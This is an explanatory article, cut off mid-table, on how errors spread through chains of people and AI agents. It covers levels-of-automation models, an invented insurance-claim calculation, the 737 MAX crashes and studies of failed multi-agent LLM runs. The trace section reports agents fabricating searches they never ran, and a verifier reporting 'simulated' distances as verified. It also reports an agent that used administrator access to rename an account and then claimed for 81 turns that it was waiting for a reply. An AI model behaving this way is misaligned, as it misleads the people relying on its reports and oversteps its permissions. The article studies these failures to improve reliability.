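# How errors spread through chains of people and AI agents, and how to model them

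## What are human-machine interaction models, and what is an error chain?

A human-machine interaction model is a simplified description of how people and machines share work. It may be a list of who should do what, an equation that predicts how long an operator will take, or a mathematical description that a computer can search for dangerous situations. Psychologists and engineers built many of the early models for pilots, air-traffic controllers and operators of remote-controlled vehicles, and much of the field's vocabulary still comes from that work. The central term is automation, which the FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a person used to carry out.

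Designers need such models to predict performance and to decide which tasks go to the person and which to the machine, often before either has done the job. Fitts's law, for example, predicts that the time a person needs to point at a target on a screen rises with the logarithm of the ratio of the target's distance to its width. The hardest use is checking that a system is safe. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) cites a prediction that a self-driving car would have to cover billions of miles before anyone could trust its safety statistics. Simulation and mathematical proof can replace part of that driving, but only if the analyst has models of the machine, its surroundings and the person.

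The person is the hardest part of a human-machine interaction to model. Wang and Pinto sort the attempts into three kinds. Descriptive models describe behaviour in words, computational models can be run to get numbers for a given scenario, and formal models support proofs that a property holds in every situation the model covers. Many of these models depend on hidden states such as workload, trust or boredom, which researchers understand loosely and cannot measure directly. Wang and Pinto add that safety analysts have traditionally included the operator only as a safeguard against the machine's hazards, although operators fail too.

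### Three classic models

In 1951 ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts planned a research programme for the US board that was developing the country's air-navigation system. They had to guess what people would do in future control systems, and *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951) describes four possibilities: full automation, automation with a human monitor, machines doing most of the work while people perform certain critical functions, and human control with better displays and computers. To help choose among them, the psychologists listed what people and machines each did better.

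| People did better at | Machines did better at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very faint light or sound | Responding fast, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and changing procedure | Holding information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for years and recalling the relevant part | Deductive reasoning, including computation |
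| Inductive reasoning, from many cases to a principle | Doing many different things at once |
| Judgement | |

Some entries on the list had better evidence than others. Experimenters had measured speed, for example. Pilots who were blindfolded and disoriented, then allowed to see only their instruments, took 1.55 seconds on average to begin levelling the aircraft. But the psychologists who put judgement on the list called it a "nebulous" ability, and they described some of their statements as little better than informed opinion. They also warned, correctly, that nobody could foresee what machines would later do. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (Naikar and colleagues, 2023) describes software that came close to human level in recognising images and surpassed people at some games. The list nevertheless became a standard way to divide up work, by giving each function to whichever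 does it better, people or machines.

People and machines can divide a task in many ways. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and examined how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. They are now known for a ten-point scale called the levels of automation. At level 1 the person does everything. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 a short list, and at level 4 a single suggestion. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes within a limited time. From level 7 upward the computer acts without waiting for approval or a veto. At level 7 it always informs the person afterwards, at level 8 only if she asks, at level 9 only if it decides to, and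 at level 10 it ignores her.

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a good deal for errors, because a distracted operator who does nothing stops the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a system's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation, because a single number is a crude description of a system that automates some stages and leaves others to a person. For example, a radar display that collects and merges signals by itself, while the controller chooses and issues every instruction, has a high level of automation in the first two stages and a low level in the last two.

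The model also includes criteria for choosing the levels. Parasuraman and colleagues observe that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. A designer therefore judges a proposed level first by how it affects the operator's mental workload, situation awareness (her grasp of what is going on), complacency, and retention of skills she no longer practises. The secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. Levels of automation have since entered official guidance, including the FAA chapter. Naikar and colleagues report that current research still relies heavily on them, but object that such models mostly describe one person and one machine.

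### Supervisory control, over-reliance and handoffs

Sheridan and Verplank's operators practised what engineers call supervisory control, in which a person plans a task, instructs a computer, watches it work and steps in when something goes wrong. An operator might order a mechanical arm on the sea floor to grip a valve and leave the movement of each joint to a computer in the vehicle. She doesn't have to control the distant machine continuously, but the machine needs some intelligence of its own, and much of her job becomes monitoring.

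Fitts and colleagues had doubted that people could monitor machines well. They argued that someone who sits inactive for long periods gets bored and may fall asleep, and can't take over in an emergency without already understanding the air traffic at that moment and shortly before it. They recommended that machines monitor people instead and make certain mistakes impossible, such as assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. They were somewhat more confident than their evidence justified. They cited Norman Mackworth's laboratory work on alertness, but they also listed the claim among the hypotheses that still needed testing in real workplaces, and Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee behind the project, expected readers to dispute it. Later research gave their doubts more support. According to Naikar and colleagues, people supervising automation tend to have trouble noticing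 that it has gone wrong and understanding the problem, and so have trouble intervening effectively.

Over-reliance on automation means trusting a system more than its reliability warrants. It can lead to inaction, when an operator misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or to action, when she follows a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence in front of her. Seldom checking an instrument is over-reliance if the instrument is mediocre, but may be a good use of the operator's time if it is very dependable.

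An "agent" here is any person or software system that receives information, decides, and passes on a result or acts; an "AI agent" is always software. A handoff is the point at which work, information or control passes from one agent to another. In a cockpit, designers usually worry about handoffs of control, as when an autopilot disconnects and the pilot has to fly. In office work, the handoff is more often one of information, as when somebody writes a summary and somebody else relies on it. A chain is a sequence of agents in which each uses what earlier ones produced, and it may branch, merge or loop back.

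### An invented insurance claim

A small chain will serve as the running example. The company, people and figures are all invented, and the figures are chosen to keep the arithmetic easy.

A policyholder reports water damage at home. A clerk enters the facts in a record. An extraction agent, software that pulls the relevant points out of longer material, summarises the record. A coverage agent applies the terms of the policy to the summary and decides what the insurer owes. A human reviewer then either stops that decision or approves it, in which case a payment agent pays the policyholder.

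The clerk, the extraction agent, the coverage agent and the payment agent each produce something, and each introduces a new error in 3% of cases. The reviewer only checks, and she catches 60% of the errors visible to her. This is her catch rate, the probability that a checker flags an error that is present.

A workflow graph is a diagram with agents as nodes and arrows showing whose output enters whose input. For the insurance claim it is a single line:

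clerk → extraction agent → coverage agent → reviewer → payment agent

The first arrow carries the record, the second the summary, the third the proposed decision with the summary attached, and the last the approval. No arrow runs from the clerk's record to the reviewer, so she cannot compare the summary with it. Nobody checks the payment agent's work, so an error in the payment itself would go unchecked. Any calculation therefore has to specify which errors count as "visible to her". The figures also don't show whether the stages tend to go wrong on the same difficult claims.

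The classic models can describe pieces of this chain. The coverage decision is at level 5, since it takes effect only if the reviewer approves. In the four-stage model, the clerk acquires information by hand, the extraction agent analyses it, and the payment agent acts. In the 1951 report, Fitts and colleagues thought that decisions belong near the point where the basic information arises, which keeps communication links short. The insurer doesn't follow this advice, since only the clerk talks to the policyholder and the reviewer is three handoffs away.

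### Fault, error and failure

Suppose a leak damages one room. The clerk's form defaults to "2" for the number of rooms, the clerk overlooks the field, and the insurer pays for two rooms. In everyday speech, any part of this could be called a mistake, but reliability engineers use separate words. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the standard definitions, which are broad enough to cover systems that include people and organisations.

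A fault is the cause of a deviation, here the form's default value. It can lie dormant for months, as long as clerks correct the field or the damage really does extend to two rooms. Avizienis and colleagues call it the "adjudged or hypothesized" cause, which is a useful qualification because naming the fault takes judgement. One investigator will blame the form and another the clerk's haste. An error is the deviation itself, in what the system stores or the people in it believe, here the "2" in the record. A failure is the wrong result that the system delivers, here the overpayment.

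Many errors never become failures. For example, an error in the number of rooms makes no difference if the policy pays a flat sum per leak. A failure can also occur when every agent has followed its instructions, because the instructions were wrong. Avizienis and colleagues say a service has also failed if it meets its specification but the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for.

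What counts as a failure depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If the system is the clerk, the wrong record is a failure because it is the finished product, but if the system is the whole insurer, the same record is an internal error. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* describes a repeating sequence in which activating a fault produces an error, the error propagates within the system until it becomes a failure, and the failure causes a fault in the next system.

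A simpler usage is enough for chains of people and AI agents. "Failure" means the wrong result that the whole chain delivers, and "error" covers the deviations along the way. An error propagates when a later agent reuses it. The extraction agent may copy "2 rooms" into its summary, or reword it as "damage to several rooms". The coverage agent may rely on the number without mentioning it, by allowing a sum that makes sense only for two rooms. An error chain is the path an error takes from the agent that introduced it, through those that reuse it, to the failure or to the point where somebody stops it.

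### How an error grows

Amplification means that an error's size, reach or consequences grow as it passes along the chain, and attenuation means that they shrink. A cap on payments attenuates the room error by cutting off part of the excess, and a reviewer who spots the wrong number removes the error. Amplification is harder to define, because "the error got worse" can mean four different things.

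An error can reach more agents. The wrong room count starts in one record and ends up in a summary, a decision and a payment file, and perhaps in the data the insurer uses to set next year's premiums. Even if the error doesn't change along the way, somebody has to find and correct each copy.

The error can grow. The coverage agent may conclude from two damaged rooms that the home is uninhabitable and add the cost of a hotel, so one wrong digit leads to a second wrong item worth more than the first.

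The error can gain false credibility. The clerk's entry was an unverified field on a form, but in the summary it reads as an established fact, and the decision cites the summary. A reviewer who finds the same number in both documents may think each confirms the other, although both numbers come from the same field. If she approves the claim, the sum doesn't change, but anyone who opens the file later will see that a person has checked the claim and will have less reason to question it.

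Finally, an error can cause an effect that nobody can undo. Until the payment agent acts, the insurer can fix the error by correcting the number and rerunning the later steps. After the payment, the insurer has to ask for its money back, and may never recover it if the policyholder has spent it. The wrong number is the same before and after the payment, so a model that tracks only the size of errors would show no change at that step.

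## What do models of one human and one machine leave out?

Most of the classic models are two-party, or "dyadic", models, which describe one human and one automated system. A level of automation, for example, specifies how one operator and one computer share one decision, but not who prepared the computer's input or who will use the result. This omission may do little harm if the system is a single autopilot, but in the insurance example it hides most of the wrong approvals.

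### Fixed tasks and isolated pairs

Naikar and colleagues criticise two-party models by drawing on studies of work such as emergency management and military operations. They concede that decades of research have shown how different levels of automation affect workload and situation awareness. They object that a designer who uses these levels considers one narrow task at a time, apart from the situation in which people will do it. But in the field studies they review, people step into each other's roles, drop or postpone tasks, and invent new ones when something unexpected happens. On US Navy aircraft carriers, a rigid hierarchy changes to a flatter organisation in some conditions, without anyone planning it.

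A related weakness of the Fitts list is that it compares what people and machines do well in general, when the better performer may change with the circumstances. It also encourages designers to assign each function to either people or machines, when the two might do better together. Naikar and colleagues cite a 2018 study of military transport scheduling, in which the software's proposals were usually out of date because circumstances had changed, including the commander's priorities. When planners could adjust the software's settings and add their own proposals, they considered a wider range of options than they might have alone. The study is weak evidence about the schedules a current AI agent would produce, because software has improved so much since 2018. But even an excellent scheduler will produce the wrong schedule if nobody tells it that the priorities have changed.

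Naikar and colleagues also doubt that people can always approve or veto a machine's proposals as the levels require. Go and chess grandmasters have sometimes been unable to tell in time whether a computer's move was ingenious or a mistake. A supervisor in that position can still approve or veto a proposal, but her approval adds little protection. Naikar and colleagues conclude that people and machines need to solve problems collaboratively. That doesn't quite follow, because a move that nobody can assess is as much of a problem for a collaborator as for a supervisor.

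Newer research allows for tasks that pass back and forth between human and machine, and often treats the two as a team. Naikar and colleagues say the large majority of these studies still involve only one human and one machine. They prefer to start with the whole network of people, tools and surroundings, using approaches such as distributed cognition and cognitive work analysis.

### Supervising many agents

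Lee (2001), in *Emerging challenges in cognitive ergonomics*, expected large numbers of agents to create a new problem. Researchers had studied people controlling two to ten agents, but Lee foresaw people supervising hundreds. He compared such groups to insect colonies. Ants influence one another through the trails they leave, and positive feedback strengthens some trails at the expense of others. The colony's behaviour comes from these interactions, so even someone who understands individual ants would find it hard to predict.

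The supervisor of such a group has to watch both the individual agents and the whole, and may miss a problem in one if she concentrates on the other. Similarly, a reviewer in an insurance office who reads every file carefully may find each one plausible. Only a count across thousands of claims would show that a suspicious number of leaks have damaged exactly two rooms since the insurer introduced its new form. But a manager who looks only at the totals will miss the one unusual claim that an agent has badly mishandled.

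Lee also criticised the field's usual statistics, which average results over experimental conditions and treat changes over time as noise. Trust in automation changes slowly, so how much an operator relies on a machine today depends partly on her earlier experience with it. A model that assumes the reviewer always catches the same share of errors leaves this out. Lee based his argument about swarms on analogy and early robotics, not on an experiment with people supervising hundreds of agents. The insurer's agents also work in a fixed order rather than organising themselves as a swarm does. But his point about divided attention still applies, because it requires only a large number of cases, which any big insurer has.

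### What counts as an automation failure?

Researchers also disagree about when automation has failed. In a 2023 article, Skraaning and Jamieson argued that the usual definition, a failure of the automated system alone, was too narrow, but that counting every human misconception about automation would be too broad. Their classification, which Cooke (2024), in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, summarises, has three categories:

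- An elementary failure is the loss of an automated function, for example because its hardware or its own logic breaks down.
- A systemic failure occurs when the automation works as designed but another part of the system leads it astray, for example by supplying false data.
- A breakdown of human-automation interaction comes from weaknesses in how the two work together, as when software enters a mode that the operator cannot see.

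"Failure" here means trouble with the automation, which is broader than the wrong result that a whole chain delivers.

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are an example of a systemic failure. Boeing had added software called MCAS, which moved part of the tail to lower the aircraft's nose when a sensor showed that the wings were meeting the air at too steep an angle. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, the difference was about 59 degrees. Both times MCAS responded to the high reading as Boeing had designed it to, by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people.

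Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigator, the NTSB, describes the tests. In a simulator, Boeing exposed pilots to an unwanted nose-down movement like the one MCAS would produce and assessed how they responded, "regardless of underlying cause", so it never simulated the false sensor reading. On the real flights, that reading also triggered a stall warning, which shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. The crews had to work out what was wrong amid these warnings, and none of them responded as Boeing had assumed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts would affect pilots.

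This test involved two parties, a pilot and a misbehaving function. Boeing left out the cause of the misbehaviour, and with it the other effects that cause would have in the cockpit.

The Lion Air aircraft's sensors had differed in the same way on its previous flight, with another crew. Those pilots eventually used two switches to cut off the automatic movements and finished the flight by adjusting the tail manually. After landing, the captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The aircraft then took off on its final flight with the sensors still about 20 degrees apart. The handoff between crews, through an engineer, was a chance to stop the error, but a model of one pilot and one automated function leaves it out.

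Cooke endorses the category of systemic failures but thinks Skraaning and Jamieson should have gone further. Automation usually works among other machines and several people who depend on one another, so she proposes predicting how the whole system will respond to a failure, rather than how one operator will. The system may reorganise and overcome the problem, or it may break down. She also questions their decision to keep human and organisational slips out of the main classification. A driver may expect too much of a Tesla because of the name "auto pilot", and a pilot may make a mistake because their training didn't match the aircraft.

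Amy Pritchett, an aerospace engineer at Penn State, similarly argues for designing people and machines as interdependent teams. *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports her estimate that technical malfunctions occur on roughly 20% of normal commercial flights and that pilots usually handle them quietly. An analyst who studies only accidents will miss these successes and underestimate how many errors people remove.

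If the system is widened until a failure can include anything from a sensor to the marketing department, experimenters will struggle to agree on what they are testing, let alone reproduce it in a simulator. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, discusses how the concept of automation failure reaches its limits as the system's boundaries expand, and favours allowing several definitions. Which definition is right depends on its use. According to van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, Skraaning and Jamieson sorted failures by their visible symptoms to help people design training scenarios. That is a reasonable way to choose scenarios, but someone tracing an error can learn from the label "systemic" only that the trouble began outside the automation, not where it began or what else it affected.

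### Wrong approvals in the insurance chain

An analyst with a two-party model might study only the coverage agent and the reviewer. The coverage agent introduces an error in 3% of claims, and the reviewer misses 40% of those errors. She therefore approves a wrong decision in

0.03 × 0.40 = 0.012, or 1.2% of claims.

But the clerk and the extraction agent have each introduced errors in 3% of claims before the coverage agent starts work. Suppose the reviewer, who never sees the clerk's record, can judge whether the decision follows from the summary but has no way of telling that the summary is wrong. The approved decision is then right only if the clerk made no error (0.97), the extraction agent made no error (0.97), and the coverage agent either made no error or made one that she caught (1 − 0.012 = 0.988). Wrong approvals are therefore

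1 − 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.988 = 0.070, or 7.0% of claims.

That is almost six times the two-party figure. The payment agent then introduces an error of its own in 3% of claims, which nobody checks, so the share of claims with a wrong outcome rises to

1 − 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.988 × 0.97 = 0.098, or 9.8%.

These figures depend on several assumptions. The agents err independently. Every early error survives and makes the outcome wrong, so no later agent corrects it and no two errors cancel out. When the reviewer catches a coverage error, somebody fixes it and she approves the claim without anyone looking for earlier errors. She never turns a right decision into a wrong one.

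Real chains will violate some of these assumptions, which can change the answer a lot. If the policy pays a flat sum per leak, a wrong room count doesn't affect the payment and 7.0% is too high. If the clerk and both AI agents go wrong on the same difficult 3% of claims, wrong approvals fall to 3%, because the errors are concentrated on fewer claims.

The calculation also helps the insurer choose what to improve. The table keeps the same assumptions and changes only what the reviewer can catch.

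| Errors the reviewer catches | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|
| 60% of coverage errors | 7.0% |
| All coverage errors | 5.9% |
| 60% of coverage and extraction errors | 5.3% |
| 60% of coverage, extraction and clerk errors | 3.6% |

A perfect reviewer who sees only the summary does worse than an ordinary one who can also compare it with the record. This assumes that checking the record doesn't make the ordinary reviewer worse at her other checks, which is optimistic if she has no extra time. Catching the clerk's errors would take independent evidence, such as photographs of the damage or a call to the policyholder.

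### When a two-party model is enough

The two-party figure of 1.2% is the share of claims in which the coverage agent makes an error and the reviewer lets it through. It is correct for that narrower question, and someone redesigning the reviewer's screen may need exactly that number.

An analyst can get the right total from a two-party model by treating the clerk, the extraction agent and the coverage agent as one machine. Together they produce at least one error in 1 − 0.97³ = 8.7% of claims, and the reviewer's checks lead to a right decision in about 19% of those. The other 81% are decided wrongly, which gives the same 7.0% of all claims. But the insurer would have to find the 8.7% and 19% figures by checking final decisions against the facts, and measure them again whenever it replaced an agent. The figures also wouldn't show which agent to improve.

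Two-party models are also simple, and researchers have tested them for decades. Lee reports that an equation based on operators' trust and self-confidence accounted for 60% to 86% of the variation in how much they relied on automation. Modeling more agents requires estimating more quantities, and a detailed model with guessed inputs can easily do worse than a simple one with measured inputs.

Sometimes the interface is the main problem. Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that the main job of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface shows what the automation is doing, including when it performs as designed and still endangers people. The 737 MAX partly supports his view, since the NTSB recommended diagnostic tools that would show pilots more clearly what had failed and what to do first. But a clearer display has limits. The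 Ethiopian crew discussed the switches that cut off the automatic tail movements, and the flight data suggest they used them. The aircraft still tended to pitch down because the tail stayed where the earlier movements had left it.

To find the source of an error, an analyst can imagine an expert with plenty of time and the same screen as the real operator. If the expert would catch the error, the problem is the display, the workload or the operator's skill, and a two-party model may be enough. If the expert would miss it because the evidence never reaches the screen, the analyst has to look earlier in the chain.

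### What a better model must include

A better model must separate inherited errors from new ones. The coverage agent introduces errors in 3% of claims, but its decisions are wrong in 8.7% because some of the summaries it receives are already wrong. An insurer that looks only at the agent's output may replace a good agent without fixing the summaries.

The model also needs to distinguish kinds of error, because an average catch rate can mislead when the mix of errors changes. Suppose half of the coverage agent's errors are in arithmetic and half are overlooked policy exclusions. The reviewer catches 95% of the arithmetic errors and 25% of the overlooked exclusions, for an average of 60%. If the insurer installs a new coverage agent that is better at arithmetic, and overlooked exclusions now make up 80% of its errors, her average falls to 39%, even though she still catches the same share of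 each kind.

Provenance is the record of where a statement came from and which agents have handled it. The 737 MAX crews received several warnings that all came from one sensor. The NTSB explains that in a highly integrated aircraft, each connected system registers the same failure, and the crews had no tool for identifying the most effective response. The insurance reviewer also needs provenance to recognise that two copies of one number are a single piece of evidence.

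A model also needs to include dependence, the tendency of two agents to err, or to miss an error, on the same cases. If the insurer adds a second reviewer who also catches 60% of coverage errors, 16% will get past both reviewers if they miss errors independently, but 40% will if they miss the same ones. If both reviewers see only the summary, neither will catch an error in it.

Many chains contain loops. When the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 of these movements in about six minutes and countered nearly all of them, but did not fully counter the last few. A test with one movement can't show whether a crew will cope with 20. The insurance chain would have a similar problem if the reviewer sent rejected decisions back to the coverage agent. If the agent returned five wrong decisions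 in a row, and the reviewer had an independent 60% chance of catching each, she would catch all five only about 8% of the time.

The model must also mark the points after which correcting an error no longer undoes the damage, such as the insurer's payment. In the Ethiopian aircraft, cutting off the automatic movements prevented further ones but didn't reverse those that had already happened.

Finally, human attention is limited. In an eight-hour day, the insurance reviewer can spend ten minutes on each of 48 claims or two minutes on each of 240. If the model fixes her catch rate at 60%, it will predict that she can review five times as many claims without missing a larger share of errors.

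## What do records of failed agent runs show about how errors travel?

Teams of AI agents offer far more material for studying how errors spread than the two 737 MAX accidents do, because their software usually keeps a trace, the full log of messages, actions and observations in one run. A researcher can use the trace to look for the step where an error entered, follow the error from agent to agent, and check whether anything in the log contradicted it. The agents in these studies are text-generating systems called large language models (LLMs), equipped with tools such as a web browser.

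### Two collections of traces

Much of the research draws on two collections from 2025. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied seven systems and produced MAST, a taxonomy of 14 failure modes. They developed it by reading 150 traces closely, then had an LLM apply it to more than 1,600. About 44% of the failures involved system design, such as an agent disobeying the task specification or repeating a step. Another 32% were misalignments between agents, such as one agent ignoring what another had told it. The remaining 24% involved verification, such as approving a wrong result. Human annotators agreed with one another at 0.88, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The LLM agreed with the humans at 0.77.

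MAST labels describe the symptoms of a failure, and the other collection, Who&When, also gives the location of the error. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gathered 184 failed attempts to answer practical research questions. Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, made 58 of the attempts, and CaptainAgent, a program that assembles a new team for each question, produced the other 126. For every attempt, human experts named the responsible agent and the step of its "decisive error".

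An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step and the later steps changed accordingly. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest one counts. Three experts spent 84 hours applying this counterfactual definition to the logs, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. When Zhang and colleagues tested LLMs of the time on the same task, the best method for finding the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best method for finding the step was right in only 14.2%.

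### Following an error from start to finish

Identifying the symptom of a failure and the step that caused it still doesn't show how the error traveled from that step to the symptom. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the whole path in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Of these runs, 88 came from Who&When and seven from the MAST collection.

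For each run they filled in an "episode record". They illustrate it with a run from another source, set in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was waiting for a reply.

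| Part of the record | What it contains | The renamed account |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | The earliest fault whose consequences reach the failure | The agent decides to rename an account instead of searching the staff directory |
| Propagation | The points at which later steps reuse the error | After the misdirected message, the agent believes Alex has the question |
| Evidence | Anything before the end that contradicts the error | Two observations in the log |
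| Detection | Who, if anyone, flagged a problem | Nobody |
| Response | What the agents then did, and whether it removed the error | Nothing |
| Consequence | The final failure | No code, no server, and an account that still has the wrong name |

In the Who&When runs, errors entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. The failure became visible a median of 5.5 steps later, but these runs are often short, so the gap covered 67% of the median run. The longest gap was 126 steps.

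In 71 of the 95 runs, the error first appeared in what an agent knew or planned, such as a list of facts or a belief about the contents of a web page. Typically the agent then sent the belief to another agent, which acted on it. Wrong decisions made with adequate information started 42% of the episodes. Fabrications, such as reporting a search that was never run, started 26%, and misread or dropped observations started 11%. Misread or dropped observations travelled somewhat further than fabrications before surfacing, a median of 8.5 steps against 5, though the 8.5 figure is based on only ten runs.

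Thirteen runs went wrong before the team started work. In ten of them, the manager of a CaptainAgent team passed on a garbled question or a different one, so the other agents worked on the wrong task. Like the insurance reviewer who sees only the summary, those agents could not have found the error even by checking every step of their reasoning.

The episode records also show that the same symptom can have several different causes. Wang and colleagues assigned the MAST label "incorrect verification" to 44 runs in which a checker approved something it should have rejected. Sixteen of these runs began with a wrong decision, 16 with a fabrication, six with a corrupted handoff, four with a misread observation and two with a defective brief. A checker would need to look at the source of a claim to catch a fabrication, and at the user's original request to catch a corrupted handoff. An insurer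 that knew only that its checks had failed wouldn't know which of these checks to add.

### Evidence that nobody used

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 runs an agent had the evidence in its input but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. Together, these 60 runs make up 88% of the 68. In one of them, a verifier noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

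This complicates the earlier test for the source of an error, which was to imagine an expert with plenty of time and the same screen as the operator. In most of these runs the evidence did reach an agent, so an expert might well have caught the error. Showing the agents more information would have done little good unless something also made them use it. Every agent in the CaptainAgent teams ran on the same model, which may partly explain why one agent so seldom noticed what another had overlooked.

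A problem was flagged in 29 runs (31%), usually by the agent that had made the error or by the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. A different agent flagged it in only three. Agents responded in 34 runs, mostly by retrying or making a new plan, but no response removed the error completely and only four removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. For example, Magentic-One's orchestrator detected that the team was stuck in a loop and changed the plan, but the team then fell into another form of the same loop.

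The finding that no response worked follows almost entirely from the choice of runs. Wang and colleagues studied only failures, and they traced each one to a fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. If the agents had removed an error completely, the run would usually have succeeded and would not be in the sample. Suppose that 200 runs each contain an early error, and agents repair the error in 105 of them. A researcher who collects only the 95 failures will find no successful repairs, even though agents repaired more than half of the errors. Aviation accident reports can mislead in the same way.

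The 88% figure for unused evidence also comes from runs that ended badly. Agents in successful runs may use contrary evidence all the time, so a model shouldn't use 12% as an agent's catch rate. The failures show that an error can persist despite both contrary evidence and an alarm, and the episode records show how this happens.

A common safeguard is to save an agent's state at intervals and return to an earlier version when something goes wrong. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to the moment before the error originated would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to information that several agents shared. Wang and colleagues based these judgements on reading the traces and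 did not rerun the agents with the safeguard in place.

### How reliable are the episode records?

Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote the episode records. A separate copy read each trace in full and filled in 38 fields following a written protocol. Claude rated its confidence as high for 38 records, medium for 55 and low for two. Wang and colleagues have no human annotations of the same fields to compare with Claude's.

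Claude did not see the human labels in Who&When. It placed the error's origin at the exact step the human experts had called decisive in 40 of 88 runs, and within one step of it in 52. It chose an earlier step in 37 runs and a later one in 11. The share within one step was 66% for the CaptainAgent runs and 45% for the much longer Magentic-One runs. The Magentic-One result is more impressive because chance agreement is less likely in longer runs. If Claude and the experts had each picked steps at random, they would have landed within one step of each other about 31% of the time in a typical nine-step CaptainAgent run, but only about 9% of the time in a 33-step Magentic-One run.

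Wang and colleagues say the two sets of labels shouldn't coincide exactly, because an origin is the first deviation and a decisive error is the step whose correction would have saved the run. They found that when Claude chose an earlier step than the experts, a plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the step the experts chose merely acted on it. This plausibly describes what the experts did, but Zhang and colleagues define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run, so the experts should often have picked the plan too. Either the experts overlooked some early errors or Claude saw errors in harmless plans, and people would have to read the runs afresh to tell which.

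AI annotators may also be weakest on the errors that travel furthest. *MASIF* (2026), a study of hidden failures inside agent runs, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label 1,828 traces. When two people checked 45 of them, they found 21 failures that the model had missed. The missed and disputed cases mainly involved evidence from distant parts of a trace, repeated appearances of one underlying error, and unclear boundaries between an error and an ordinary intermediate step.

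Wang and colleagues searched the text of all 184 Who&When traces, which required no annotator, and found that 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs had crashed after a content filter at the company supplying the model rejected a request from the orchestrator. In 25 of these runs, the harness, the software that runs the agents and connects them to their tools, then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The human experts had blamed the orchestrator in four of the 25 and another agent, mostly the one that browsed the web, in the other 21.

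The experts may still have been right, since the web agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash, but nobody knows whether the team would have recovered from it. About 16 of the 95 episodes end this way, which makes the link between the early error and the final answer particularly uncertain in those cases. The crashes also show that a workflow graph that includes only the agents can leave out the component that produced the failed result. In the insurance example, that component would be a payment system that sends a default amount whenever the coverage agent times out.

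### What a 17-fold amplification means

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used traces to measure amplification in a single agent and four kinds of team. In an independent team, agents work separately and the system joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator checks the members' work before combining it. Members of a decentralised team debate with one another, and a hybrid team has both an orchestrator and some direct contact between members. The study tested these arrangements with up to nine models on six benchmarks, which covered web research, financial analysis, planning in the game Minecraft, office work, software repair and command-line work. All 260 configurations had matched computing budgets.

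The paper reports that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These figures can't mean that the teams give that many times as many wrong answers as a single agent. The single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks, so even a team that failed on every task would have only 1.9 times as many failures.

The large figures are "trace-level" factors. Kim and colleagues define these as the extra computational work caused by coordination failures between agents, and estimate them from the tokens (the word fragments that LLMs read and write) in the traces. They refer readers to their section 4.4 for details, but it gives only confidence intervals, of 14.3 to 20.1 for the independent teams and 3.8 to 5.0 for the centralised ones, and no formula. The measure doesn't correspond to any of the four kinds of growth in the insurance example. A team can do a lot of extra work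 because of misunderstandings and still deliver the right answer.

Their task-level factor is closer to what most readers would expect:

task-level amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

Kim and colleagues put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The overall success rates they report imply slightly lower values, shown in the third column.

| Arrangement | Tasks solved | Failures relative to one agent | Trace-level factor |
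|---|---|---|---|
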